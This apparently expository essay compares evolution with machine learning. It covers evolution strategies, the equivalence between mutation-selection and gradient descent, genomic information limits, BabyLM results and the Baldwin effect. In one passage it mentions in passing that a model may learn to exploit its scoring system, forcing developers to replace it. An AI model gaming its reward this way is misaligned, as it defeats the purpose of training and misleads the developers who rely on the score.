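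Researchers long doubted that evolution strategies could work for large language models. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, report the first successful use of them to fine-tune all the weights of models with billions of weights. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) introduces a more efficient method called EGGROLL, which builds each random change by multiplying two thin matrices. In its most efficient version, changing a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights takes 8,192 random numbers instead of nearly 17 million. Each change is very restricted, but the sum of many can point in any direction. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate that at this width the restriction adds only 0.098% to the sampling noise, under a simplified model of the loss. They also tested a variant that needs half as many evaluations per random change, on models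 with up to 14 billion weights. Given the same amount of time, it did better than EGGROLL in eleven of fourteen settings and was never significantly worse.

A rough estimate of the gradient is therefore sometimes good enough, at least for fine-tuning a model that already works. Evolution strategies score many variants, use the scores to update one central model, and discard the variants, so the method involves no reproduction, despite its name.

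### Mutation and selection as gradient descent

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, study a procedure closer to natural selection. They start with one neural network and add a small random number to every weight. If the loss falls or stays the same, they keep the mutated network. If the loss rises by d, they keep the mutated network with probability e^(−kd), where k sets how strict the selection is. Otherwise, they return to the old network. Then they repeat the process.

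We can see why this imitates gradient descent by looking at a single weight whose slope s is positive, so that raising it makes the loss worse. Mutations raise and lower the weight equally often, but the procedure keeps every mutation that lowers it and rejects a few that raise it, more of them when the slope is steeper. On average the weight falls by kσ²s/2 per step, where σ is the typical size of a mutation. This is a gradient descent step with a learning rate of kσ²/2. If the procedure rejects every harmful mutation, the average movement is still downhill but no longer depends on how steep the slope is.

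The proof assumes that the weights fully determine the loss and that the mutations are very small and random, with an average of zero. It doesn't require a population. It doesn't cover methods in which networks exchange information or change their structure.

Whitelam and colleagues checked the result by training networks to reproduce a sine wave, including one with eight hidden layers and 7,489 weights and biases. The weights averaged over 100 separate runs were almost the same as those from gradient descent, but they no longer matched when the mutations were large enough.

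Individual steps are much noisier than the average. In the version that rejects every harmful mutation, their formulas imply that this network's average downhill movement per step is about 150 times smaller than its typical random movement. The network still learns because the downhill movements add up over many steps while the random ones partly cancel, but it needs far more steps than gradient descent would.

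Grimmer considers this result useful for engineers but "scientifically inert" for evolutionary biologists, because the rule for keeping mutations comes from physics, whereas in nature a mutation spreads or disappears according to how many offspring its carriers have. His own proof starts from population genetics and shows that gradient descent faithfully simulates an evolving population if the programmer adds a particular kind of random noise, whose size depends on the mutation rate and on changes in the population's variance. The Adam optimizer also needs a change to its momentum term. The proof applies to asexual populations with continuous genotypes, so it doesn't directly cover wolves or people, who reproduce sexually and inherit discrete units of DNA. Grimmer answers the objection about DNA by saying that the mathematics of traits like leg length has always been continuous.

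Grimmer also describes work by Kucharavy and colleagues, who derived a similar equivalence and used it to connect two findings. When mutation rates are high, selection in populations of digital organisms favours genomes that tolerate mutations over those with the highest fitness. Gradient descent on random batches can likewise settle in flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights barely increase it. Links like this are more informative than a shared formula because researchers can test them in both evolving populations and gradient descent.

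### Evolution as a kind of learning

*Towards a Theory of Evolution as Multilevel Learning* (Vanchurin, Wolf, Katsnelson and Koonin, 2021) goes further and describes life itself as a learning system. It divides the variables in such a system by how fast they change. An organism's surroundings can change within seconds. Its body and behaviour adjust within minutes or hours, as when bacteria switch from digesting glucose to galactose. The genome changes more slowly still, since a mutation usually takes many generations to spread through a population.

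Information flows both ways between these levels. Genes guide the body's fast responses, which the theory treats as predictions about the environment. Over many generations, the results of those responses change the genes. Vanchurin and colleagues call this return flow "back-propagation", also the name of the algorithm that computes gradients in neural networks. But they explain that in biology it consists of mutation and selection and is much slower.

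The theory assumes most of the likeness instead of proving it. Its first principle is that every evolving system has a loss function that falls during evolution. Its equations then make the slower variables follow gradient descent, and they define the loss as

H = −T log φ,

where φ is fitness and T is a constant that the theory compares to temperature. Someone who doubts that evolution works like gradient descent can reject these assumptions. Vanchurin and colleagues call their work an outline and say they still have to derive testable predictions from it.

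### Information and credit

The two processes differ greatly in how much information they can gain from one step. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (2022) argues that selection can add less than about log₂(N/2) bits of useful design information per generation, where N is the average number of offspring per pair of parents. In a stable population, two of the N offspring survive to breed. Selection therefore picks one out of every N/2, and specifying that choice takes log₂(N/2) bits. With four offspring per pair, the limit is one bit.

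The limit applies to information that affects an organism's body and behaviour, so a genome can grow faster by gaining DNA that does nothing. It is also a long-term average, which a species can exceed for a while, for example when it regains an organ that its ancestors lost. For the design of the brain, the paper's estimate is less than one bit per generation. If the human and chimpanzee lineages separated six million years ago and a generation lasts 25 years, 240,000 generations have passed since the split. At one bit each, that is 30 kilobytes, about as much as a text file of 5,000 words. This figure is rough. The limit is easy to prove for asexual reproduction without mutation, but sexual reproduction can combine useful genes from different families, which makes the calculation harder.

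A step of pretraining can supply much more information than a generation of natural selection. If a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 1/8, each token supplies up to three bits of new information, and a batch of a million tokens supplies up to three million. The model retains only part of this, but the gap is still enormous. The gap shrinks in reinforcement learning. For example, when the only reward is whether a program passes its tests, each attempt supplies at most one bit, however long the program is.

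Gradient descent also makes better use of the information it gets. Backpropagation computes a separate slope of the loss for every weight, using only as much computation as a few runs of the network. An animal's number of offspring is a single score for all its genes together. A wolf with an excellent new gene for eyesight may still die young because of a bad gene for immunity or a fall through the ice. In one standard model that Otwinowski and LaMont cite, a new variant with a 1% fitness advantage has a 99% chance of dying out.

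Selection can still separate good genes from bad ones in a large enough population. Sexual reproduction puts the same gene into many different bodies, and over time its average effect determines whether it spreads. Selection also doesn't need a gradient, so it can act on mutations that duplicate a gene or add a body segment, while ordinary gradient descent can only adjust the weights engineers have provided.

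### Moving targets and lost learning

The results that make evolution look most like gradient descent assume that fitness depends only on an organism's own traits. In nature, it often depends on competitors as well. A tree that grows taller than its neighbours gets more light. Once all the trees have grown taller, none gets more light than before, and each has to maintain a longer trunk. Selection favoured every step, but the average tree may be worse off. Parasites have a similar effect because they adapt to their hosts' defences. Vanchurin and colleagues regard parasites as an unavoidable part of life.

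The loss function in pretraining mostly stays fixed. The text doesn't become harder to predict as the model improves, and no rival model adapts to exploit its mistakes. There are exceptions later in training. A model that learns a game by playing against copies of itself faces an opponent that improves as it does, and developers may replace a scoring system after a model learns to exploit it. These cases resemble evolution among competitors more closely than pretraining does.

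Pope argued that the processes also differ in whether later learners inherit what earlier ones learned. *A framework for parsing heritable information* (2019) points out that an organism can pass on only as much of what it has learned as it can store in the "bottleneck stage" between generations, such as a fertilised egg. By contrast, a model's weights hold everything it learned in training, and a developer can copy them in minutes. Some writers use the loss of learning at death to explain why human progress came so suddenly.

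### Which arguments the mathematics helps

The equations support Yudkowsky and Soares's general claim about search. Both processes favour changes that help under present conditions, along with any side effects, and neither looks ahead. The proofs also answer the objection that evolution is too random to compare with gradient descent. Mutations are random, but selection among them can follow the gradient on average.

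This isn't enough to support the argument about unintended goals. The proof by Whitelam and colleagues compares two ways of adjusting the weights of the same network, so it doesn't address Pope's objection that selection adjusts genes rather than the brain itself. Correlated responses make it reasonable to expect side effects from training, but researchers have to study the models to find out whether those side effects include new goals.

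The equations also can't predict a sudden jump in capability. Lande's equation gives the change over one generation from the current G and β. Both change as the population evolves, so many small steps could add up to steady progress, a long standstill or a rapid rise.

The likeness could even mislead people who forecast computing needs, because two searches can move in the same direction while using very different amounts of computation. A developer who measured the slopes of a billion weights by changing one at a time would have to run the model about a billion times, while backpropagation takes the equivalent of a few runs. Forecasters who start from the computation that evolution used therefore need a separate estimate of how much more efficient engineers' methods are.

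## How much evolution supplies before learning begins

A child learns her first language from far fewer words than a language model needs. A popular explanation is that evolution has in effect pretrained her, and Amodei relies on it when he places pretraining between evolution and human learning. But whatever she inherits has to fit in her genome, which holds much less information than a language model. The explanation therefore depends on how much a genome can hold, and on whether it encodes knowledge or mainly a good way of acquiring it.

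### The gap between children and models

*Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023) cites an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year. At the higher rate, a child has heard about 98 million words by age fourteen. Llama 3, an open model from 2024, trained on 15 trillion tokens. Tokens are on average a little shorter than words, but this is still more than 100,000 times as much language as the child has heard.

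*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), which reports on a competition to train models on only as many words as a child encounters, gives a smaller gap between models and children, of three or four orders of magnitude. Llama 3 exceeds that range because developers have kept adding text, which has widened the gap as models have improved.

The ratio is a flawed comparison. Llama 3 also learned to program and to answer questions about law and chemistry, which few fourteen-year-olds can do. The child also learned from seeing, touching and moving things, which a word count doesn't include.

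### What fits in a genome

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, so it can store two bits:

3.1 × 10⁹ base pairs × 2 bits = 6.2 × 10⁹ bits, or about 775 megabytes.

*Lost in translation* compares the amount of information in the genome to the contents of an old compact disc, and calls it implausible that every part of the genome matters to the brain. In his argument with Karpathy, Patel put the genome at three gigabytes, which is about four times too high because it allows a whole byte for each base pair when two bits are enough. The lower figure strengthens his point that the genome can't specify every connection.

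Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, estimates how much space a full wiring diagram would need. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with more than 1,000 connections each, which makes at least 10¹⁴ connections. Picking out one target among 10¹¹ neurons takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits, so the diagram needs

10¹⁴ connections × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 460 terabytes.

This is roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Even at one bit per connection, the diagram would be 16,000 times too large.

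A small animal's genome has room for a full list of the connections between its neurons. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a table of every possible connection between them takes about 90,000 bits, while its genome holds about 200 million. The human genome is only about thirty times larger than the worm's, which is too small to list the connections in a human brain, so it has to contain rules for growing the brain instead.

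People could inherit a lot of knowledge despite this arithmetic, because short rules can describe complicated networks. Zador's example is the instruction to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules of the game. The instruction fits in one sentence, although carrying it out takes a great deal of computation. The genome's 775 megabytes could also store every word a child hears by age fourteen as plain text, at six characters a word.

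The genome is still far smaller than the base model a developer starts with when fine-tuning. The 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, or about 180 times as much as the genome. Evolution can also have added only a little since humans split from chimpanzees. If the rough limit of 30 kilobytes for that period is right, any knowledge of language that evolved after the split has to fit within it, along with every other change to the body and brain.

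### The genomic bottleneck

Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. He argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning. Spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and a mouse raised by a mother of another species still digs like its biological parents.

He explains this by comparing two species that are equally capable as adults. One has 98% of its adult ability at birth, while the other has 50% and needs a month to learn the rest. More young of the first species survive that month, so it outcompetes the second. Learning is an advantage when the surroundings change too quickly for genes to keep up. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

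The genome often supplies a framework that experience fills in. When rat pups first leave the nest, their brains already have cells that map the space around them, each active in a particular place. The pups inherit the ability to make these maps but learn the map of each place from experience. Zador suggests that language may work similarly, with inherited circuits that help a child learn whichever language she hears.

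He also thinks the bottleneck may be useful. A rule that has to describe millions of connections can't depend on the details of one task, so it should generalise well. The visual and auditory parts of the cortex, for example, have similar wiring. He cites one lungfish, whose genome is more than 40 times the size of ours, as evidence that genomes could have been larger. This is weak evidence, because DNA that does nothing can also enlarge a genome.

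### A small network that builds a larger one

*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a compact code can produce a network that works before it learns anything. Each neuron in a large network has a label made of binary digits, loosely modelled on the molecules that help growing nerve fibres find their targets. A much smaller "genomic" network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Applying it to every pair sets all the connection strengths in the large network.

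The researchers train the large network briefly on a task, then train the genomic network to reproduce the resulting weights as closely as it can. They use the genomic network to generate a new large network and start again. For the simplest task, they repeated this 500 times. The procedure aims to minimise

J = E₀(G) + γH(G),

where G is the genomic network, E₀(G) is the large network's error before any learning, H(G) is the amount of information in the genomic network, and γ sets how heavily that amount counts. In the experiments they fixed the size of the genomic network and minimised the error.

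| Task | Compression | Score before any learning | Score after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | About 98% |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | About 98% |
| Sorting photographs into ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| Playing the video game BeamRider | 492-fold | Close to the trained score | Twice the untrained score |
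| Making a simulated cheetah run | 4.9-fold | Close to the trained score | Runs, often by odd methods |

A network with random weights would score about 10% on the first three rows. BeamRider performance stayed high even at about 3,500-fold compression. The human brain would need around 600,000-fold compression, but larger networks may be easier to compress by this method because the length of each label grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. Multiplying the number of neurons by a thousand adds just ten binary digits to each label. Nobody has shown that a genomic network this small could encode anything as complicated as a brain.

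On the photographs, the compressed networks started at a higher score, then improved along the same curve as a network that had reached that score from random weights. Their better start let them skip the early part of training but didn't make them learn faster afterward.

How well the networks transferred to new tasks depended on how much the tasks had in common. Networks built for digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than randomly initialised ones. Networks built for the photographs learned to read house numbers in one pass through the data instead of about twenty. Copying all the uncompressed weights worked equally well, so the genomic network had kept what mattered for the new task in 92 times fewer numbers. When the researchers transferred only the first layer, the compressed version did better, reaching 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes instead of 4.8. Transferring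 only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from scratch. These results fit Zador's idea that compression keeps general features, but only in layers that contain such features.

The cheetah experiment further supports his idea. Random networks often learned to move by tumbling or sliding on their backs, while the compressed ones learned only ordinary running. When the researchers increased gravity by half, the compressed networks adapted much faster than uncompressed copies, which first had to unlearn their tricks.

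The method has a serious flaw as a model of evolution, because the genomic network learns from weights that the large network acquired during its "lifetime", as if children could inherit their parents' memories. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this is biologically unrealistic. Their experiment shows that compact codes for working networks exist and that gradient descent can find them. Natural selection would have to find them without using what each generation had learned.

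### Selecting for the ability to learn

Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, remove this flaw. They give each network in a population starting weights, train it for a while with gradient descent, and score it on the result. The highest-scoring networks become parents. Their offspring inherit the weights the parents had before training, with small random changes. Learning therefore affects which networks reproduce but not what their offspring inherit, as in the two-level search described earlier.

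After 2,000 generations of this, the evolved networks had no ability at birth to balance a pole on a moving platform. They kept it up for an average of 5.28 time steps out of 1,000, compared with 6.88 for untrained networks, a difference that was not statistically significant. Ordinary gradient descent and ordinary selection, used separately, both reached 1,000. The evolved networks still behaved differently from untrained ones. When Midler and Pan Vazquez gave them random positions and speeds, they pushed left or right in the same situations as successful networks more often than chance would predict.

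The other task was to learn facts about living things, such as that a canary can fly and sing. Over 4,000 generations, the networks' error before training again did not improve, but they learned much faster. An unevolved network took 1,597 passes through the data to reach more than 99% accuracy, while one evolved for 4,000 generations took 148. Midler and Pan Vazquez see this as support for the Baldwin effect, in which the ability to learn influences the course of evolution.

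The speed-up is impressive, but the networks were tiny and the whole experiment ran on a laptop. Selection and learning also used the same task, so the result doesn't show that evolution can prepare a learner for something new. The networks had no bottleneck either, since offspring inherited every weight. The speed-up also took a lot of computation. With 100 networks per generation and 100 training passes for each, evolution used 40 million passes to save each later learner about 1,450.

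Some of the gain may also come from the evolved weights being larger. The weights began between −0.1 and 0.1, and the random changes alone would have moved a typical weight by about 0.6 over 4,000 generations. In some networks, larger starting weights speed up learning regardless of their pattern. Similarly, when Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the weights of a compressed digit network, its score fell to chance, but it still learned much faster than usual. Shuffling the weights that Midler and Pan Vazquez evolved would show how much of the speed-up depends on the pattern of the weights.

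The two experiments had nearly opposite results because they optimised networks for different things. Shuvaev and colleagues minimised error before learning, which produced networks that started out capable but learned no faster. Midler and Pan Vazquez selected on error after learning, and their networks learned quickly but were useless beforehand. Natural selection acts on an animal's whole life, so it can favour both ability at birth and fast learning.

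### Knowledge, a learning algorithm or a reward

Neither experiment shows which kind of inheritance explains how quickly people learn. Zador emphasises inherited behaviour and frameworks for learning. In 2019 he doubted that simply scaling up neural networks would match even a spider or a mouse, and recommended searching for better wiring rules. He also wrote that neural networks couldn't approach a four-year-old's command of language. Language models have since made that claim out of date without any genomic bottleneck, although their success is little guide to how much data they should need.

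Karpathy suspects that models already rely too heavily on memorised knowledge, and points out that AI agents do poorly on tasks that go beyond what the internet covers. If he is right about the cause, more training text would help only as far as it improved a model's ability to learn and solve problems.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later founded Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that evolution has probably prepared people well for vision, hearing and movement, which their ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours partly because she already sees well. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and these are far too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. Sutskever concludes that people may simply have "better machine learning".

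This is a good argument that people don't inherit knowledge of mathematics. It is less convincing as an argument that inherited knowledge doesn't help them learn such subjects, since a student who learns to program already has years of practice with language, space, and cause and effect, and some of those abilities may rest on inherited knowledge. If people do have a better learning algorithm, evolution still supplied it. A learning algorithm may be short, so it would fit through the genomic bottleneck much more easily than a large body of facts.

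Sutskever thinks evolution also supplied part of the reward. When a model learns by reinforcement, it may take thousands of steps before it gets a score. A value function estimates how well the model is doing before then, just as a chess player who loses a piece can tell she has made a mistake before the game ends. Sutskever suggests that emotions do something like this for people, and that evolution built them in. Emotions are simple compared with what people learn, so they wouldn't need much of the genome. But he thinks a value function only saves time, and that the more basic problem is that models generalise much worse than people.

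Sutton goes further and denies that language models provide a starting point at all. He told Patel in *Richard Sutton* (2025) that knowledge has to be about something experience can confirm or refute, and that a system without a goal has no right answer to check against. Patel takes Sutton's position to imply that an AI able to learn continually wouldn't need a separate training phase.

Patel replied that models trained with rewards on mathematics problems do have right answers to aim for. Sutton answered that mathematics is mostly computation, whereas an agent has to learn about the physical world from consequences. That may limit how far the success in mathematics extends, but reinforcement learning still needed a pretrained model to achieve that success. Patel also pointed out that people learn by imitation. An Arctic hunter can't work out by himself how to find, kill and safely prepare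 a seal, so he copies his elders. Sutton accepted this but regards imitation as a small addition to trial and error.

### Training on a child's share of text

Researchers can test what a learner needs to inherit by training models from random weights on as many words as a child hears. The yearly BabyLM Challenge does this, with a limit of 100 million words on its main track. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that some models matched a Llama model with 70 billion weights on a grammar test. The test uses pairs of sentences, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps", and a model passes if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability. A learner can therefore acquire a lot of grammar from as many words as a child hears, without inheriting any.

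The models did less well at understanding, and all of them scored below humans on a set of tasks that includes judging whether one sentence follows from another. Charpentier and colleagues also describe a study in which models trained on 100 million words did much worse than children on the unspoken rules of conversation, such as saying no more than necessary.

The winning models in the first BabyLM competition beat Llama 2, a much larger model, on the competition's own evaluation, but in 2025 no entry on the main track beat the 2024 winner. Some earlier gains had come from training on the same text many times. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reported a strong link between computation and performance even with little data. The organisers then limited models to about ten passes through the text, because no child hears the same sentences hundreds of times, and the link largely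 disappeared.

*BabyBabelLM* (2025) cites work in English, French and German in which training language models on speech addressed to children did not consistently improve their grammar. This suggests that what children hear explains at most part of how quickly they learn.

*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced that the 2026 challenge would add a track in which models learn English, Dutch and Chinese. *Qwenfant* (2026) improved on its baseline by 11 points on this track, partly by training on text that a large language model had summarised and translated. The small model stayed within its word limit, but it benefited indirectly from the far larger amount of text used to train the large one. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) comes closer to testing an inherited head start. It trains a model first on what it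 calls structural data, then on the three languages. It also warns that a common measure of data efficiency depends heavily on when in training researchers compare models, so claims that a method needs several times less data deserve some caution.

### What more pretraining can change

Data efficiency can mean the total amount of data a learner needs from the start, or the amount it needs to learn a new skill once it has a foundation. More pretraining increases the total by definition, so by that measure it can't bring models closer to children. If pretraining plays the role of evolution, the fairer comparison is between the data a child needs after birth and the data a model needs after pretraining. More pretraining could reduce what the model needs at that stage, as training on photographs reduced the data needed for house numbers.

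The strongest evidence for this comes from in-context learning. The BabyLM organisers considered testing models with prompts instead of fine-tuning, but found that 100 million words were too few for robust in-context learning to develop. They cite research in which the circuits needed for in-context learning appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That is at least 25 times the number of words a child hears by age fourteen, and children learn from a few examples long before then. Children may therefore inherit something that a model has to build during pretraining. This fits Patel's view that evolution supplies a way of learning, and also explains why pretraining can be slow and still produce a fast learner.

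Once a model has this ability, it can use new information well. Karpathy notes that a model asked about a book often gives a roughly correct answer from memory, but does much better with the relevant chapter in its context. A context of a million tokens can hold a textbook, but only as many words as a child hears in between six weeks and five months. Sutton objects that a model that doesn't change after a surprise hasn't really learned from it. Patel replies that models do change course within a context, for example when they detect an error in a proof and try another method.

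More pretraining may improve this kind of learning without making it last. Sutskever doubts that even a hundred times more scale would transform what models can do, because he thinks people learn by some principle that current methods lack. Benchmark scores alone can't settle whether more pretraining makes models better learners, since a model can improve by seeing more examples as well as by learning more from each one. A better test would teach the same unfamiliar skill to models with different amounts of pretraining, and count how many examples each needs to learn it and still have it in a later conversation.

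## Whether biology goes from general learning to specialised adaptation

AI training goes from general to narrow. Human development often does too, since a newborn who could learn any language grows up fluent in one or two. It is much less clear that species do this over many generations. Biologists have good evidence that flexible responses sometimes became fixed and inherited. But many specialist species had no especially flexible ancestor, and some generalists descend from specialists.

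### Generalists, plasticity and learning

A generalist species can live in many conditions or on many foods, while a specialist depends on only a few. Brown bears, for example, eat berries, roots, fish and deer, whereas giant pandas eat almost nothing but bamboo.

Plasticity is the ability of one genome to produce different traits in different conditions. *From natural theology to the extended synthesis* gives the example of the water flea *Daphnia*, which grows protective spines only when it detects predators. Learning is a kind of plasticity in which experience changes the brain.

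A generalist doesn't have to be a good learner. Comma butterfly caterpillars eat nettles, elm, willow and currants without learning anything about them. Killer whales learn very well, but some populations live mostly on salmon. People call a base model general both because it covers many subjects and because it picks up new tasks easily.

A plastic response can become permanent. In genetic assimilation, a trait that used to appear only in certain conditions comes to appear regardless of conditions, because selection has changed the genes that control it. The Baldwin effect applies a similar idea to learning. Animals that can learn a useful skill leave more offspring, so selection favours genes that make the skill easier to learn, and eventually the skill may become innate. This doesn't require anything an animal learns to enter its genes.

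### How learning gives selection a slope to climb

Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, simulated the Baldwin effect with an extreme example. An organism's brain has 20 possible connections, with one gene for each, and the brain helps the organism only if all 20 are set correctly. Selection can't build up the right combination gradually, because 19 correct settings are worth no more than none. Hinton and Nowlan compare finding the right one among the 2²⁰ (1,048,576) combinations to searching for a needle in a haystack.

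They then add learning by giving each gene three possible forms. A 1 produces the correct setting, a 0 produces the wrong one, and a ? leaves the setting open. Harvey (1993), in *The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks*, sets out the details. The population has 1,000 organisms, and at the start half of the genes are ?s, with the rest split evenly between 1s and 0s. Learning is pure guesswork. On each trial, an organism picks a random setting for every ?, and it stops when all 20 settings are correct or after 1,000 trials. Its fitness is

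F = 1 + 19 × (1,000 − i) / 1,000,

where i is the number of the successful trial, or 1,000 if it never succeeds. Fitness therefore runs from 1 for an organism that never succeeds to 20 for one born with every setting correct. Offspring inherit their parents' ?s, but not the settings their parents found.

An organism with even one 0 can never succeed. In the first generation, about three organisms in 1,000 have no 0s (0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.003). Harvey calculates the average fitness of these organisms, which depends on how many settings they have to learn.

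| Number of ?s (all other genes correct) | Average fitness |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1.01 |
| 15 | 1.29 |
| 12 | 3.14 |
| 10 | 7.87 |
| 9 | 11.65 |
| 5 | 19.39 |
| 1 | 19.96 |
| 0 | 20.00 |

An organism with ten ?s has 1,024 combinations to try, so it has about a 62% chance of finding the right one in 1,000 trials. If one of those ?s becomes a 1, its average fitness rises by almost half, even though nine settings are still open. Learning therefore lets selection build up the correct genes gradually, whereas without learning the same gene would give no advantage unless the other 19 were already correct.

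Fitness barely increases near the top of the hill, because an organism with one ? usually succeeds within a couple of guesses. Replacing that last ? with a 1 raises its fitness by only 0.2%. Hinton and Nowlan gave this as the reason some genes stayed learnable. According to Houghton's (2024) summary of their result in *Cooperation as well as learning*, the 0s had disappeared after about 20 generations, but around 45% of the genes were still ?s.

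Harvey found that chance also helps keep ?s in the population. Within about ten generations of the first success, half or more of the population's genes typically come from that one organism, so its ?s spread along with its 1s. Random differences in which organisms breed can then eliminate the last 1 at some position, after which every organism has to learn that setting. This happened at one or more positions in 19 of his 20 runs. Between 6% and 20% of genes were still ?s after 500 generations, and he could not explain the original figure of 45%.

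Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2015), in *Phenotypic plasticity, the Baldwin effect, and the speeding up of evolution*, showed that populations without learning can solve the problem, although Hinton and Nowlan had reported that they never did. The correct combination took over within 150 generations in 14 of 100 populations whose genes were only 1s and 0s. In Hinton and Nowlan's model, a perfect organism breeds 20 times as often as the others, and about one in 19 of its offspring inherits the full set of genes, so on average it has slightly more than one perfect offspring. The set can therefore spread, whereas Hinton and Nowlan had thought that mating would break it up first.

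Santos and colleagues also found that 100,000 organisms without learning need only about 28 generations, roughly as fast as 1,000 learners. The learners make up to a million guesses per generation, so adding one organism helps about as much as adding ten guesses. Learning may still be more efficient, because a guess takes far fewer resources than producing another animal. But the advantage depends on the number of genes and trials. With 30 genes and still only 1,000 trials, even a very large population of learners would need more than 1,000 generations.

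Keesing and Stork (1990), in *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, evolved networks to recognise patterns and found that evolution was fastest with an intermediate amount of learning. If every individual learns the task completely, genetic differences barely affect performance and selection is weak, as at the flat top of the hill in Hinton and Nowlan's model.

Hinton and Nowlan also assume in their simulation that an organism can recognise success, and they acknowledge that this ability would have to evolve first. So even in their model, learning doesn't start from a blank slate.

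### When an induced trait becomes inherited

Experiments on fruit flies show that genetic assimilation can happen in real animals. In *Selection of the genetic basis of an acquired character*, Waddington heated developing flies to 40°C for four hours, and some of them grew wings that lacked a small cross-vein. He bred one line from the affected flies and another from the unaffected ones, repeating the heat treatment in every generation. After 15 generations, heat produced the defect in more than 90% of the first line and less than 16% of the second. By the twelfth generation, a few flies in the first line lacked the vein even without heating.

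Ordinary selection can explain this without the flies inheriting an effect of heat. Suppose that many genes contribute to a fly's tendency to lose the vein, and that the vein disappears when this tendency exceeds 10. The flies start with values between 2 and 8, and heat adds 4, so heated flies lose the vein if they started above 6. Breeding from those that lose it combines their genes and raises the population's values, until some flies exceed 10 without heat.

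Waddington also exposed fly embryos to ether, which made some develop something like a second pair of wings. According to *Inheritance of Acquired Traits in Insects and Other Animals*, the trait appeared in untreated flies after fewer than 30 generations of selection. Researchers who repeated the experiment in 1996 found that selection had favoured particular variants of the gene *Ubx*. *A mechanistic basis for genetic assimilation in natural fly populations* (2025) describes a newer version of the heat experiment and likewise traces assimilation to gene variants already in the population rather than to changes caused by the heat.

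The flies didn't learn anything, and the missing vein was an advantage only because Waddington chose to breed from flies that lacked it. His experiments demonstrate a mechanism, but they can't show how often it operates in nature.

*Plasticity-led evolution as an intrinsic property of developmental gene regulatory networks* gives a good theoretical reason to expect plasticity to lead evolution at least sometimes. When conditions change suddenly, a population is unlikely to have the right mutations already, and it may die out before they arise. A plastic response can keep it alive in the meantime.

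The evidence from wild populations is mixed. *Genetic assimilation of ancestral plasticity during parallel adaptation to zinc contamination* (2023) compares sea campion plants from the coast with plants adapted to polluted soil at old mines. Some genes differ in activity between the two even without zinc. Among those whose changes were large enough to compare, evolution had reversed the ancestral response to zinc in 68% and strengthened it in 28%. So for most of these genes, the original response moved activity in the wrong direction or too far.

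*Plastic responses to past environments shape adaptation to novel selection pressures* (2025), which also compares coastal and mine plants, finds more support for plasticity. It links three-quarters of the fixed differences in gene activity to ancestral plasticity. But its test is looser, because a gene can qualify by responding either to zinc or to salt, which coastal plants already had to cope with.

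A family of roundworms is a clearer case of flexibility coming first. Their common ancestor could develop different mouthparts for different foods. *A histone demethylase links the loss of plasticity to nongenetic inheritance* reports that several of its descendant lineages have independently lost this ability.

Evidence that learned skills became innate is weaker still. Santos and colleagues use the term "Baldwin effect" only for cases that need new genes, and they wrote in 2015 that the effect had no clear empirical support. They cite one claimed example but consider it speculative. In that example, flexible timing of the breeding season may have helped birds called dark-eyed juncos settle on the Californian coast.

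### Specialists without flexible ancestors

Species can also specialise without learning. Sea campion has no brain, and its populations at mines adapted to zinc through genetic change. A tapeworm lives in its host's gut and absorbs food through its skin, having lost the gut its ancestors had. Neither case requires an ancestor that was unusually good at adapting to new conditions.

Specialisation is common because being good at one thing often makes an organism worse at another. A beak strong enough to crack hard seeds is clumsy for picking insects out of bark. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) cites biologists who argue that a generalist has traits suited to various environments, but never the best combination for any one of them. Where conditions stay the same, a specialist can therefore outcompete a generalist.

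Evolution can also turn specialists into generalists. The comma butterfly's caterpillars eat a broad range of plants, but its ancestors' caterpillars probably fed only on nettles and closely related plants. So we can't assume that specialisation is an evolutionary dead end or that generalists are closer to the ancestral form.

### How varied environments favour adaptable genomes

Selection can't favour a trait because it will be useful in the future. It can still produce genomes that adapt easily to new conditions, if those conditions resemble past ones in the right way. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, tested this by evolving small logic circuits towards goals such as

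(x XOR y) OR (w XOR z),

where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. Some populations always had the same goal. For others, the goal changed every 20 generations, for example by replacing one XOR with EQ, which is true when both inputs match. All the goals shared a structure, with one operation on x and y, another on w and z, and a third that combined the results.

After a few thousand generations, the populations with changing goals could adapt to each change with one or two mutations, often within a single generation. Populations with a fixed goal took about a dozen times as many generations to adapt when their goal changed. The circuits that evolved under changing goals had developed separate modules for different operations, and a mutation in the right place could switch one module without disturbing the others.

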